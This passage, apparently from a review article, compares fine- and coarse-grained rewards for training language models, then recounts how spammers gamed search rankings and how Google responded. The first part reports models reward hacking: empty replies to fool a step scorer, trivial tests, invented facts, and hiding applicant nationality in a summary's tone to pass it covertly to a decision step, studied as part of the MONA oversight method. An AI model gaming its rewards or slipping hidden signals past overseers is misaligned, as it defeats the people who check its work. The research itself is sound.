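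The last two rows are the closest to a direct test of reward fineness, and their results are almost identical. The large difference in reasoning errors appears only in the models that were not first trained on human solutions, where replacing the final-answer check with a whole-solution scorer removed most of the errors. The scorer was trained only on final-answer labels, yet it agreed more often with human judgements of individual steps (85%) than with those labels (77%). A single score can therefore reflect the quality of the reasoning if the scorer has learned to recognise it.

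The reasoning figures are rough. The 3.4% could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8%, depending on how many raters had to agree on an error. Training lasted only five rounds, and the team kept the version with the fewest wrong answers, so the study could not reveal a late collapse like the ones in PURE.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for step labels. The OpenAI team trained scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Scorers trained on step labels were better at picking correct solutions than those trained on outcome labels. The team's largest step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. On newer exam questions, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes.

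The step scorer's lead grew with the number of attempts. Choosing the best of many attempts can favor solutions that the scorer overrates, so this is mild evidence of robustness. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the model could not learn what the scorer overrated. The PURE experiments later trained a policy with a scorer based on the same human labels, and the policy learned to send empty replies.

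### Scores for sentences and clauses

The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, described near the beginning, isolates the effect of reward placement better than it first appears to. The sentence scores were changes in toxicity, so they add up to the whole-text reward minus a constant. The two versions therefore ranked finished texts identically and differed only in where they placed the reward. This is close to the safe form of reward shaping.

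The larger drop in toxicity did not make the text less natural. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, was 9.6 before training, 9.8 with sentence scores and 11.8 with the single score. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the same detector produced both the reward and the final toxicity measurement, so the experiment might have missed exploits that fooled the detector.

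The team's other experiment, on longer answers to factual questions, used three scorers. One scored each clause for relevance, another scored each sentence for accuracy, and the third gave the whole answer one score for completeness. Human raters judged the resulting answers better than those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. The two methods differed in their criteria and human labels as well as in how finely they scored answers, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

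The team then removed one scorer at a time.

| Scorers used in training | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance scorer | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No accuracy scorer | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness scorer | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance scorer, the model copied long passages from its reference material, which raised the completeness score. The relevance score, the finest-grained, had been limiting this exploit of the completeness score, the coarsest. Without the accuracy scorer, the model gave short, direct answers and invented many of the facts. Wu and colleagues never trained on a single scorer, so the experiment does not show how far a model would exploit clause-level scores with no other scores to balance them.

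### Keeping the scorer up to date

In most of these experiments, the scorer stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could drift towards text unlike the scorer's training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example with a step scorer trained on 10,000 attempts. The step reward kept rising during training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that keeps updating its scorer during training. The policy writes answers, a mechanical check marks each one right or wrong, and the scorer learns from these marks before training continues, so nobody has to label individual steps. The scorer is itself a language model, and its token scores follow the same formula as the implied scores in preference optimisation. It is trained so that the sum of its token scores predicts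 whether the answer is correct. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested this kind of scorer earlier and found that adding step labels brought no further improvement. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME adds the token scores to the outcome reward instead of replacing it.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, PRIME raised the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the version trained only on worked examples. This gain comes from all of the reinforcement learning, not just the token scores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that the method is limited to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. An updated scorer also depends on the accuracy of the outcome check. If PRIME were trained on the programming problems with the replaceable tests, the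 check would mark hacked answers correct, and the scorer would learn to reward the tokens that replaced the tests.

The labels used to train a scorer can change how a policy exploits it, even when the rewards are equally fine-grained. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on scores from a human-labelled step scorer learned to write empty or nonsensical replies. When the step scorer had learned without human labels, the policy instead wrote a single step and stopped. The researchers then trained another scorer with supervised learning on step labels produced by the unsupervised scorer. The empty and nonsensical replies disappeared, which suggests that the human labels had caused them.

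### Judging steps by foresight

The best argument for finer feedback is that it can avoid encouraging exploits that take several steps. An agent might take an action that looks innocent but makes a later evaluation easier to game. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rated each action separately, and later ratings did not count towards the reward for earlier actions, training would not encourage such steering.

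Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate before seeing the results. An agent can therefore still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

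The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Its reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
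- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision.
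- **A camera and two blocks.** In a small simulated grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In the two language-model environments, ordinary training used exactly the same step scores as MONA and still produced hacks. MONA prevented them by stopping later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps.

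MONA also depended on the overseer judging by foresight. In the loan task, the team tried replacing that judgement with the results of having a frozen model finish the task. The trained model learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. Many automated step scorers are likewise trained on whether a solution eventually succeeds. Their scores may work well when the final check is sound, but they do not meet MONA's condition.

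### More scores, more surfaces

The opposing view is that every added score gives the model something else to exploit. This objection applies to MONA too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but an agent can still gain by making the current step look better than it is. They name flattery as a problem MONA cannot solve. Stock phrases, unnecessary hedges and padded sentences also fit within one step, so MONA offers little protection against most local exploits.

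They advise designers to score moderately fine steps, making each step the largest unit they can judge accurately. A single token is usually too small to judge for usefulness, and a long project may be too large. On-policy distillation supports the caution about single tokens. It usually credits each token only with its own score, much as MONA does with steps, and student models still learned to write loops.

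A drawback of MONA is that an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The researchers do not recommend it for current systems and suggest trying better monitoring first.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This weakens another argument for finer scores, because it suggests that outcome rewards face no inherent statistical barrier. But a polynomial factor can be large in a long task, so finer scores may still greatly reduce the training needed.

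### The missing experiment

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge step scorers by their effect on the policy they train. A direct comparison of finer and coarser rewards would apply this standard to ordinary writing, where hedges, filler and stock phrases matter most. Researchers would train three copies of one model on the same prompts, using the same scorer's judgements. The first copy would receive a score per answer, the second a score per claim or sentence, and the third a score per token. Each run would continue long enough for any late collapse to appear. Human readers who knew nothing about the training would then rate the answers and mark local exploits.

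None of the comparisons above does all of this. The toxicity experiment kept the reward the same but used very short texts. The comparison of whole-solution and step scorers on GSM8K stopped after five rounds. ScalePRM compared step-level credit with a single verdict from the same scorer, but only in mathematics.

The experiment would also need two versions of the finer rewards. In one, the separate scores would add up to the same total as the single score. In the other, they would be added without that constraint, so extra claims or tokens could raise the total. If local exploits increased only in the second version, the cause would be the way the scores are combined. If they increased in both, the placement of the scores would itself be a cause.

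## How page text and links were used to game search rankings

Nobody has yet run that experiment on language models, but early search engines scored pages much as its second version would score answers. They gave separate credit for each word and set no fixed total, so an owner could raise a page's score by adding more of the right words. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a mid-2000s guide by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina that drew on experts at a search company, distinguishes between a page's relevance, which is how well it matches a particular query, and its importance, which is how prominent it is on the web as a whole. Search engines judged relevance mainly from text and importance mainly from links, and spammers learned to fake both.

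### Credits for words

The classic measure of relevance is TF-IDF. The term frequency, or TF, is a word's share of all the words on the page. The inverse document frequency, or IDF, is higher for words that appear on fewer pages. In the version that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give, the score of page $p$ for query $q$ is

$$\sum_{t \in p,\; t \in q} \text{TF}(t)\cdot\text{IDF}(t)$$

where the sum covers the words that the page and the query have in common.

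Suppose a camera shop has a 300-word page that mentions "camera" 6 times, which gives the word a TF of 0.02. If the owner pastes "camera" another 100 times at the bottom, the TF rises to 106/400, or 0.265. The page now scores about 13 times as high for the query "camera" but is no more useful to readers. Repetition is the obvious trick because the owner has little control over the IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages.

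Measuring a word's share of the page also favours very short pages, just as precision favoured answers with one safe claim. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page (1998) describe a major search engine that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult. Counting mentions instead would have favoured long pages.

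Search engines usually gave more weight to words in a page's title, and Google's prototype did the same for words in large or bold type. Some engines also split web addresses into words, so spammers created addresses beginning with strings such as "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case".

### Stuffing and hiding

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe four ways of filling a page with words.

| Technique | What the spammer does | Purpose |
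|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats a few chosen words | A high score for a few queries |
| Dumping | Adds many unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary | Some score for a great many queries |
| Weaving | Inserts chosen words at random into copied text, such as a news article | Repetition that simple filters miss |
| Phrase stitching | Joins sentences from different sources | Quick content that matches several topics |

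Repetition is also known as keyword stuffing. Dumping works best on queries with rare words, because few good pages compete for them.

Pages stuffed with keywords put readers off, so spammers hid the keywords. The simplest method was white text on a white background, which a crawler (the program that collects pages for a search engine) read like any other text. With cloaking, the spammer's server recognised a crawler by its internet address or by the name it sent, gave it a stuffed page, and gave everyone else a normal one. Other spammers used a script to immediately redirect visitors to a different page. Crawlers of the time did not run scripts, so they indexed the original page, which visitors never saw.

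Meta tags are labels in a page's code where the owner can list keywords, and browsers do not display them. They were meant to help search engines, but owners lost nothing by listing false keywords. In 1998, Brin and Page reported that efforts to use such labels had largely failed because people abused any text that readers did not see. Engines gave the tags less weight or ignored them, and in 2009 Google announced that it did not use the keywords tag for ranking.

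### Limiting the value of repetition

A search engine can also keep counting words but give less credit for each repetition. BM25, a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this. In its basic form, a word that appears $tf$ times on a page earns a weight of

$$\frac{tf\,(k+1)}{tf+k}$$

which the formula then multiplies by a measure of the word's rarity. The constant $k$ sets how quickly the credit levels off, an effect called saturation. A common choice is 1.2.

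| Mentions of the word | Weight without saturation | Weight with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.17 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.20 |

The second mention adds 0.38 to the word's weight, while mentions 11 through 100 add a total of 0.21. A spammer can still roughly double the weight by repeating the word, but cannot raise it a hundredfold.

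The full formula also adjusts for page length by multiplying the $k$ in the denominator by $1-b+b\,L/\bar{L}$, where $L$ is the page's length, $\bar{L}$ the average length and $b$ is often 0.75. On a page four times the average length, a single mention scores 0.45 instead of 1. A hundred mentions still score 2.12, so the adjustment penalises padding around a word much more than heavy repetition of it.

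Saturation applies to each word separately, so it does little against dumping. For the query "cheap camera lens", a page that mentions each word once scores 3 before the rarity weights, while a page that repeats "camera" a hundred times scores 2.17. This is sensible when the page really is about cheap camera lenses, but it also means a spammer gains more by listing many different words than by repeating one.

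### Detecting spam from its statistics

Researchers then looked for signs of spam that did not depend on any one trick. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004) that machine-generated pages differ from ordinary pages in measurable ways. They measured pages' links, content and changes over time, and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam.

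A few web pages have a great many links and most have only a few, with the counts following a fairly regular curve. Sometimes far more pages than the curve predicts have exactly the same number of links. Most of those pages turned out to be spam that one program had produced from a single template.

The team also checked random samples by hand. Spam made up 61 of 751 pages (8.1%) from one crawl and 37 of 535 (6.9%) from another. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used these figures and a higher one for whole sites to estimate that 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam.

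A grammatical page could still be spam. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes large numbers of spam pages from a handful of servers in Germany. A program had assembled them by taking grammatical German sentences from a large collection. A test for random words would not have caught them, because each sentence was correct on its own.

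Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, measured how well such clues work together. They took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a Microsoft crawl, read every page and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. They then compared the spam and non-spam pages on many features.

| Feature | How it related to spam |
|---|---|
| Words in the title | Pages with 24 or more were more likely than not to be spam |
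| Average word length | Half the pages averaging 8 letters were spam, and every sampled page averaging 10 |
| Compression ratio | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Variety of common words | Spam rose sharply on pages that contained at least 75% of the 500 commonest words |
| Likelihood of three-word sequences | Spam was more common at both extremes |

A high average word length came from run-together terms such as "freemp3", which targeted people who leave out the space when searching. The compression ratio is a page's uncompressed size divided by its compressed size. Compression software replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to the first copy, so repetitive pages have higher ratios. A typical page had a ratio of about 2.1.

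For the last feature, the team estimated the probability $P$ of each three-word sequence from how often it appeared in the whole collection. A page with $n$ sequences then scored

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i, w_{i+1}, w_{i+2})$$

A page of random words contains improbable sequences and scores high. Repetitive spam probably explains the excess at the low end.

No single feature was enough to detect spam. Long titles, for example, appeared on only 1.2% of pages, and even the best feature, the compression ratio, missed most of the spam. The team therefore trained a decision tree, which sorts pages by a series of yes-or-no tests, and then combined ten such trees in two ways.

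| Detector | Spam pages caught | All pages misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Label nothing as spam | 0% | 13.8% |
| Compression ratio only | 27.9% | 12.0% |
| One decision tree, all features | 82.1% | 4.6% |
| Ten trees, equal votes | 84.4% | 3.3% |
| Ten trees, each concentrating on earlier errors | 86.2% | 3.1% |

The best detector wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the honest pages (199 of 14,804), but about one in eleven of the pages it flagged was honest. Microsoft's crawler had already removed some spam, so the remaining pages may have been harder than average to classify.

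Ntoulas and colleagues trained and tested the detector on separate pages from a single crawl, so the test measured how well it recognised the spam of August 2004, not how well it would cope once spammers knew the features. They did anticipate one way spammers might respond. An early feature was the share of a page's text made up of common words, which is low when a spammer picks words at random from a dictionary. A spammer could raise that share by repeating "a" many times, so the team also counted how many different common words a page contained.

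### Links as a measure of importance

A page's owner controls its text but not, in principle, the links that other people make to it. Brin and Page built Google around this difference. Their measure of importance, PageRank, counts a link for more when it comes from an important page and for less when that page has many other links. With $N$ pages on the web, page $i$ has the score

$$p_i = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)}$$

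The sum covers every page $j$ that links to page $i$, and $\text{out}(j)$ is the number of links on page $j$. The damping factor $c$ is usually 0.85. (Brin and Page leave out the division by $N$, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

Brin and Page explain the score by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random. At each page, the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there. A computer calculates all the scores together by starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

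In one variant of PageRank, the bored surfer jumps only to a single page or a chosen group of pages. Brin and Page wrote that this variant can make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system" to gain a higher ranking. In ordinary PageRank, the surfer may land on any page. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, recall that people at first also considered this version highly resistant to spam, because a few changes to local links have little effect on scores that depend on the whole web.

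When Eiron and colleagues calculated PageRank for 100 million pages, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic, and all 11 seemed to have ranked that high through the same kind of link manipulation.

### How a link farm works

A link farm is a group of pages that one spammer controls and links together to raise the score of a target page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) shows how much a farm can raise that score and which arrangement of links raises it most.

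Take a farm with $k$ supporting pages and no links from outside. Every supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let $p_0$ be the target's score and $p$ the score of each supporting page. A supporting page has one link and passes its whole contribution to the target, while the target divides its contribution into $k$ parts:

$$p_0 = \frac{1-c}{N} + ckp \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,p_0}{k}$$

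Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$p_0 = \frac{(1-c)(1+ck)}{N} + c^2 p_0$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by $1-c^2$, which equals $(1-c)(1+c)$, leaves

$$p_0 = \frac{1+ck}{(1+c)N}$$

With $c = 0.85$ and 1,000 supporting pages, the target scores $460/N$. A page with no incoming links scores $0.15/N$, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000.

| Arrangement | Target's score |
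|---|---|
| No links to the target | $0.15/N$ |
| 1,000 pages link to the target, which has no links | $128/N$ |
| 1,000 pages link to the target, which links back | $460/N$ |
| Two farms of 1,000 pages, whose targets link only to each other | $851/N$ each |

Links from the target back to the supporting pages raise the target's score from 128 to 460 because they keep the score circulating within the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no arrangement of a single farm gives the target a higher score. To reach this maximum, the supporting pages must link only to the target, and the target must link only to some or all of the supporting pages.

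Each extra supporting page adds about $0.46/N$ to the target's score, and the thousandth adds as much as the first, so PageRank had no equivalent of saturation. The extra score comes from the bored surfer's random jumps, which give every page $0.15/N$. Even a worthless page therefore had a small positive score that its owner could pass to the target, much as trivial steps with positive scores raised the total reward for a mathematical solution. Spammers were limited by the cost of hosting each page and sometimes of giving it its own domain name, but by the mid-2000s these costs had fallen far enough for farms to be common.

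Spammers could gain more by cooperating. When the two targets in the last row of the table link only to each other, the supporting pages receive only the score from random jumps, and more of the score stays with the targets. But when Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina modelled ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 supporting pages each, with the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm gave away more score than it received and would have scored higher alone. When every target linked to every other target, all ten farms gained, and the smallest gained the most.

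### Buying and planting links

When link farms in an alliance gain unequally, some have a reason to pay others. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that some alliances rested on a financial agreement between a client and a service provider, and they suggest that a large farm could charge the other members for what it loses by staying. Spammers also bought expired domain names. Other sites often still linked to the old pages, so the buyer acquired those links too.

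A link from a real site can raise a page's score far more than a farm page can. Suppose a blog post has a score of $100/N$ and ten links, one of which a spammer has planted in a comment. That link raises the score of a farm's target page by about $31/N$, the same gain as adding 67 supporting pages. The spammer pays for the farm pages, but posting a comment is almost free, and software can post thousands.

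Spammers also posted links to their sites on message boards, guest books and wikis. Some got their sites into web directories whose editors did not check carefully. Others published useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that contained hidden links to spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a set of such pages a honey pot. When people linked to these pages, they unknowingly raised the score of the spam.

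### Google bombs

Google also credited a link's clickable words, called anchor text, to the page the link pointed to. Brin and Page did this because other people often describe a page more accurately than its own text does, and because anchor text can describe an image or a program that has no text.

The rule also let strangers decide which queries a page would match. In a Google bomb, many people link to the same page with the same phrase. In the best-known case, bloggers in 2003 linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's White House biography. The biography became Google's first result for the phrase, even though the page did not contain it. Few other pages competed for those words, so the campaign did not need many links.

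Most Google bombs were jokes or political protests, but a spammer could use the same method by putting "cheap flights" in the text of links throughout a link farm. In January 2007, Google announced that a change in how it analysed links had reduced the effect of many Google bombs. It had preferred an automatic fix to editing individual results by hand.

### Spreading trust from checked pages

Search companies employed people to find and remove spam, but they could check only a tiny part of the web. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, extends a small number of human judgements to more of the web. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good sites.

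The calculation is the same as for PageRank, except that the bored surfer jumps only to sites that a person has checked. Brin and Page had thought a variant much like this one would be very hard to manipulate. Trust starts at the checked sites. Each site divides its trust among the sites it links to, and 15% is lost at each step, so a site many links away from every checked site receives little.

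The effect on a link farm follows from the earlier equations. The supporting pages no longer receive anything from random jumps. If the links from outside the farm carry a total of $\lambda$ to the target, the two equations become

$$p_0 = c\lambda + ckp \qquad\qquad p = \frac{c\,p_0}{k}$$

and the target's score is $c\lambda/(1-c^2)$. The number of supporting pages has cancelled out. A farm of a million pages with no links from trusted sites scores zero. If some trust does leak in, the farm can still recirculate it and give the target 3.6 times what it would get without the farm, but one supporting page achieves that as well as a million.

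Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. They needed starting sites that could reach as much of the web as possible through links, so they ranked sites by running PageRank with every link reversed. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers kept only sites that appeared in a major directory, inspected the top 1,250 by hand and chose 178. Each had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university or government body, that was likely to keep it that way.

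To measure the effect, "Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores. The first group held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. The paper sampled 50 sites from each group. It could classify 748 of the 1,000, and 135 of those were spam. It then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups.

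| | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Spam near the top | Almost 20% of the second group | Virtually none in the first five groups |
| Spam further down | Highest in groups 9 and 10, at about 50% | Increased towards the lower groups, with 31% in group 11 |

Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly kept their places. The method was much weaker further down the ranking. In the first ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero whether they were good or spam. No outside expert had time to judge the sites, so one of the researchers judged them all himself after watching search company staff at work.

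Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used the same idea to detect farms directly. They compared a site's ordinary PageRank $p$ with the score $\tilde{p}$ it would have if random jumps led only to known good sites. The ratio $(p-\tilde{p})/p$ is close to 1 when nearly all of a site's score comes from pages that nobody has vouched for. On the AltaVista index, the method flagged about 25,000 sites, and roughly 95% of them were the targets of very large farms. The flags were therefore reliable, but this result does not measure how many farms the method missed.

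An alternative is to look for groups of pages that link to each other so densely that they multiply the score they receive from outside. The targets in an alliance can multiply that score by nearly $1/(1-c)$, or about 6.7. But bloggers who often cite each other can produce the same pattern, so a high multiple is only a reason to look more closely.

### The nofollow tag

TrustRank still has trouble with planted comments, because the link is on a good site. In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search agreed on a simpler remedy. A site could label a link "nofollow", and the engines would give the linked page no credit for it. Blogging software could automatically add the label to every link in a comment. In the earlier example, the planted link would lose its value of $31/N$.

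The companies announced the tag without figures for its effect. It removed the ranking benefit on sites that used it, but comment spam continued. Posting took so little effort that spammers had no need to check which blogs used the tag, and readers could still click on the links. The tag also removed credit from helpful links, since the software could not distinguish them from advertisements. In 2019, Google began to treat the tag as a hint instead of a strict instruction, which allowed it to use some of those links again.

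## How search engines later fought spam, and what it cost

The nofollow tag removed the reward from one kind of link. In 2011 and 2012, Google went further and began to lower the rankings of whole sites that seemed low-quality or whose owners had broken its rules. An owner who bought links could now lose traffic that the site had earned honestly, so spam became riskier. Google's mistakes also did more harm to the sites it misjudged.

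### J.C. Penney's links

In February 2011, David Segal reported in the New York Times article *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* that the department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert working with the newspaper found 2,015 pages, many unrelated to clothes, that linked to the store with phrases such as "little black dress". The company denied any part in placing the links and fired its search consultants.

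Google responded with a manual action, a penalty that staff apply to a site. The store's average position across 59 searches fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. An automatic change had begun to lower it before the penalty, but only to about 4. The penalty lasted roughly three months.

Google had already caught the site breaking its rules three times, but the warnings had not deterred whoever was buying the links. Google's automatic systems failed to stop the scheme during the Christmas shopping season. A manual action could end it within hours, but staff could review only a tiny share of the web.

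### Panda judges the whole site

Google next targeted content farms, companies that published huge numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. The articles were grammatical and on topic, so keyword filters had little to detect.

Google launched its Panda update in the United States in February 2011. To develop it, the company first sent pages to outside testers and asked whether they would give the site their credit card number, or give their children medicine that it prescribed, as Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Chew On Wired's Interview With Cutts & Singhal On Farmer Update* (2011) recounts. Engineers then looked for measurable signals that separated the sites people trusted from the rest.

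Panda noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). An extension in April 2011 affected about 2% of American queries and sometimes used data on which sites people had blocked (Google, 2011). In most other languages, the August launch affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

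These percentages measure only how much the results changed. Better evidence of improvement comes from a browser extension that let people block sites. Panda had not used the extension's data, yet it demoted 84% of the several dozen domains that people blocked most. That suggests Google was catching sites that users disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites Panda also demoted.

Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) warned that poor content on part of a site could lower the whole site's rankings. This gave owners a reason to remove weak pages. Suppose a site has 100 good pages that attract 1,000 visits a day each and 900 weak ones that attract 20 each. If a site-wide demotion cuts visits to every page by 30%, the good pages lose 30,000 visits a day, which is more than the 18,000 that all the weak pages attracted before the demotion.

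| Situation | Visits to good pages | Visits to weak pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google judges each page separately | 100,000 | 18,000 | 118,000 |
| Google demotes the whole site | 70,000 | 12,600 | 82,600 |
| Owner deletes the weak pages and the demotion ends | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

When Google judged each page separately, every weak page added visits. When Google judges the whole site, weak pages lower the ranking of the others, so the owner does better by deleting them. But if Google has wrongly judged the 900 pages to be weak, the owner must either delete useful material or accept fewer visits.

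### Penguin and the limits of punishment

Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted the keyword stuffing and link schemes of the previous decade. It noticeably changed 3.1% of English queries and, because Polish results contained more spam, 5% of Polish ones (Google, *Another step to reward high-quality sites*, 2012). A larger revision in May 2013 affected 2.3% of English queries in the United States (Cutts, *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*, 2013). Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, had said that "noticeable" roughly meant a change near the top of the results. Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) reported that Penguin seemed to hit mainly sites with many poor incoming links.

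Penalizing a site for bought links deters spam more than ignoring the links does. Suppose the links cost 1,000 dollars and earn 10,000 if they go unnoticed, and Google detects 80% of such purchases. If Google only ignores the links it detects, buying them still makes an average profit of 1,000 dollars ($0.2 \times 10{,}000 - 1{,}000$). If it also penalizes the site, and the owner loses 5,000 dollars in traffic as a result, buying links loses 3,000 dollars on average.

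Site owners do not control who links to their sites. Once bad links could hurt a site, a competitor had a reason to buy some that pointed to it. In October 2012, Google gave owners a tool for disowning links. Sites that removed their bad links after Penguin demoted them still had to wait for Google to run Penguin again, and the last wait lasted almost two years. In September 2016, Google made Penguin run continuously and changed it to discount spam links instead of demoting the site. Google kept manual penalties, but it had made its automatic system a somewhat weaker deterrent to reduce the harm from mistakes and sabotage.

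### Raters, hand-built signals and secrecy

Panda's testers were part of a larger system. Google pays thousands of people around the world to rate search results, using guidelines it has published in full since 2015. Raters judge the quality of a page and how well it meets the needs behind a query. Engineers use the ratings to compare a proposed version of the ranking system with the current one, and some of Google's ranking models also learn from them, but a low rating does not directly demote the page that received it.

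Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, testified in 2023 in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which a judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He said that handing the entire ranking to a deep-learning system would be risky because it would be very hard to control. Google did use such systems, but as parts of a larger ranking process.

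Another exhibit contains notes from government lawyers' February 2025 interview with HJ Kim, a Google engineer. Kim said that engineers had built most signals by hand so that they would know what to fix when something broke. For most signals, this meant fitting a curve to data such as page text, clicks and raters' labels, then choosing the thresholds. If spammers learned to exploit a signal, engineers could inspect and adjust it without retraining everything else.

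Google also relied on secrecy. In its May 2011 guidance on Panda, and again when it announced Penguin, it said it would not disclose its signals because people would use them to game the results. The Panda guidance instead offered 23 questions, such as whether a reader would expect to see the article in a printed magazine. Google repeated the argument in January 2026, after the antitrust court had ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, told the court that spammers could use leaked spam scores to evade detection. Google also had a commercial reason to resist sharing, but the danger is plausible, since a spammer with the scores could test pages against them before publishing.

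### Learning to recognise spam

Google needed machine learning as well as hand-built signals. In 2018 it launched SpamBrain, a system that learns to recognise spam. Google reported that SpamBrain found almost six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. In December 2022, Google began using it to detect sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them, and cancelled the credit from those links.

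More detections can mean a better detector or more spam. Google has said its systems keep more than 99% of search visits free of spam, but that figure depends on the company's own definition of spam. SpamBrain also makes it harder for site owners to contest a mistake. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google notifies owners about manual actions and considers appeals, but sends no notice when SpamBrain demotes a site.

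### Rules about purpose

By 2024, software could write passable articles on any subject, so sentence quality was an even weaker sign of spam. The rules in Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) therefore focus on why someone published a page. The first bans producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. The second covers buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation. The third, on site reputation abuse, covers renting space on a site that is still respected.

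Google mostly ranks individual pages, but it also uses some site-wide signals, and this kind of renting exploited them. Rijo explains that a new section of a trusted site starts with an advantage. A seller of payday loans could pay a newspaper or university to host its page and benefit from a reputation that the host had taken years to earn. One practitioner Rijo cites put the price at $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host.

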